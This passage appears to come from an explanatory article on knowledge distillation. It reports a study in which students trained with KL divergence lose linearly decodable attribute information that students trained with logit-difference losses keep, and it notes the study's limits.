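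The difference matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on generated pictures of birds to predict the species and one attribute, such as the colour of the crest. They trained students on the teachers' outputs and tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each student's representation.

| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
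|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would score 0.03 on the attribute. The student trained with KL divergence classified species as well as its teacher but lost almost all the linearly decodable information about the attribute.

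Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested this on language models, and their theorems cover only the last representation before the output. A small logit distance would also not show whether single dimensions match, because the two spaces could still differ by any invertible linear map, including a rotation.
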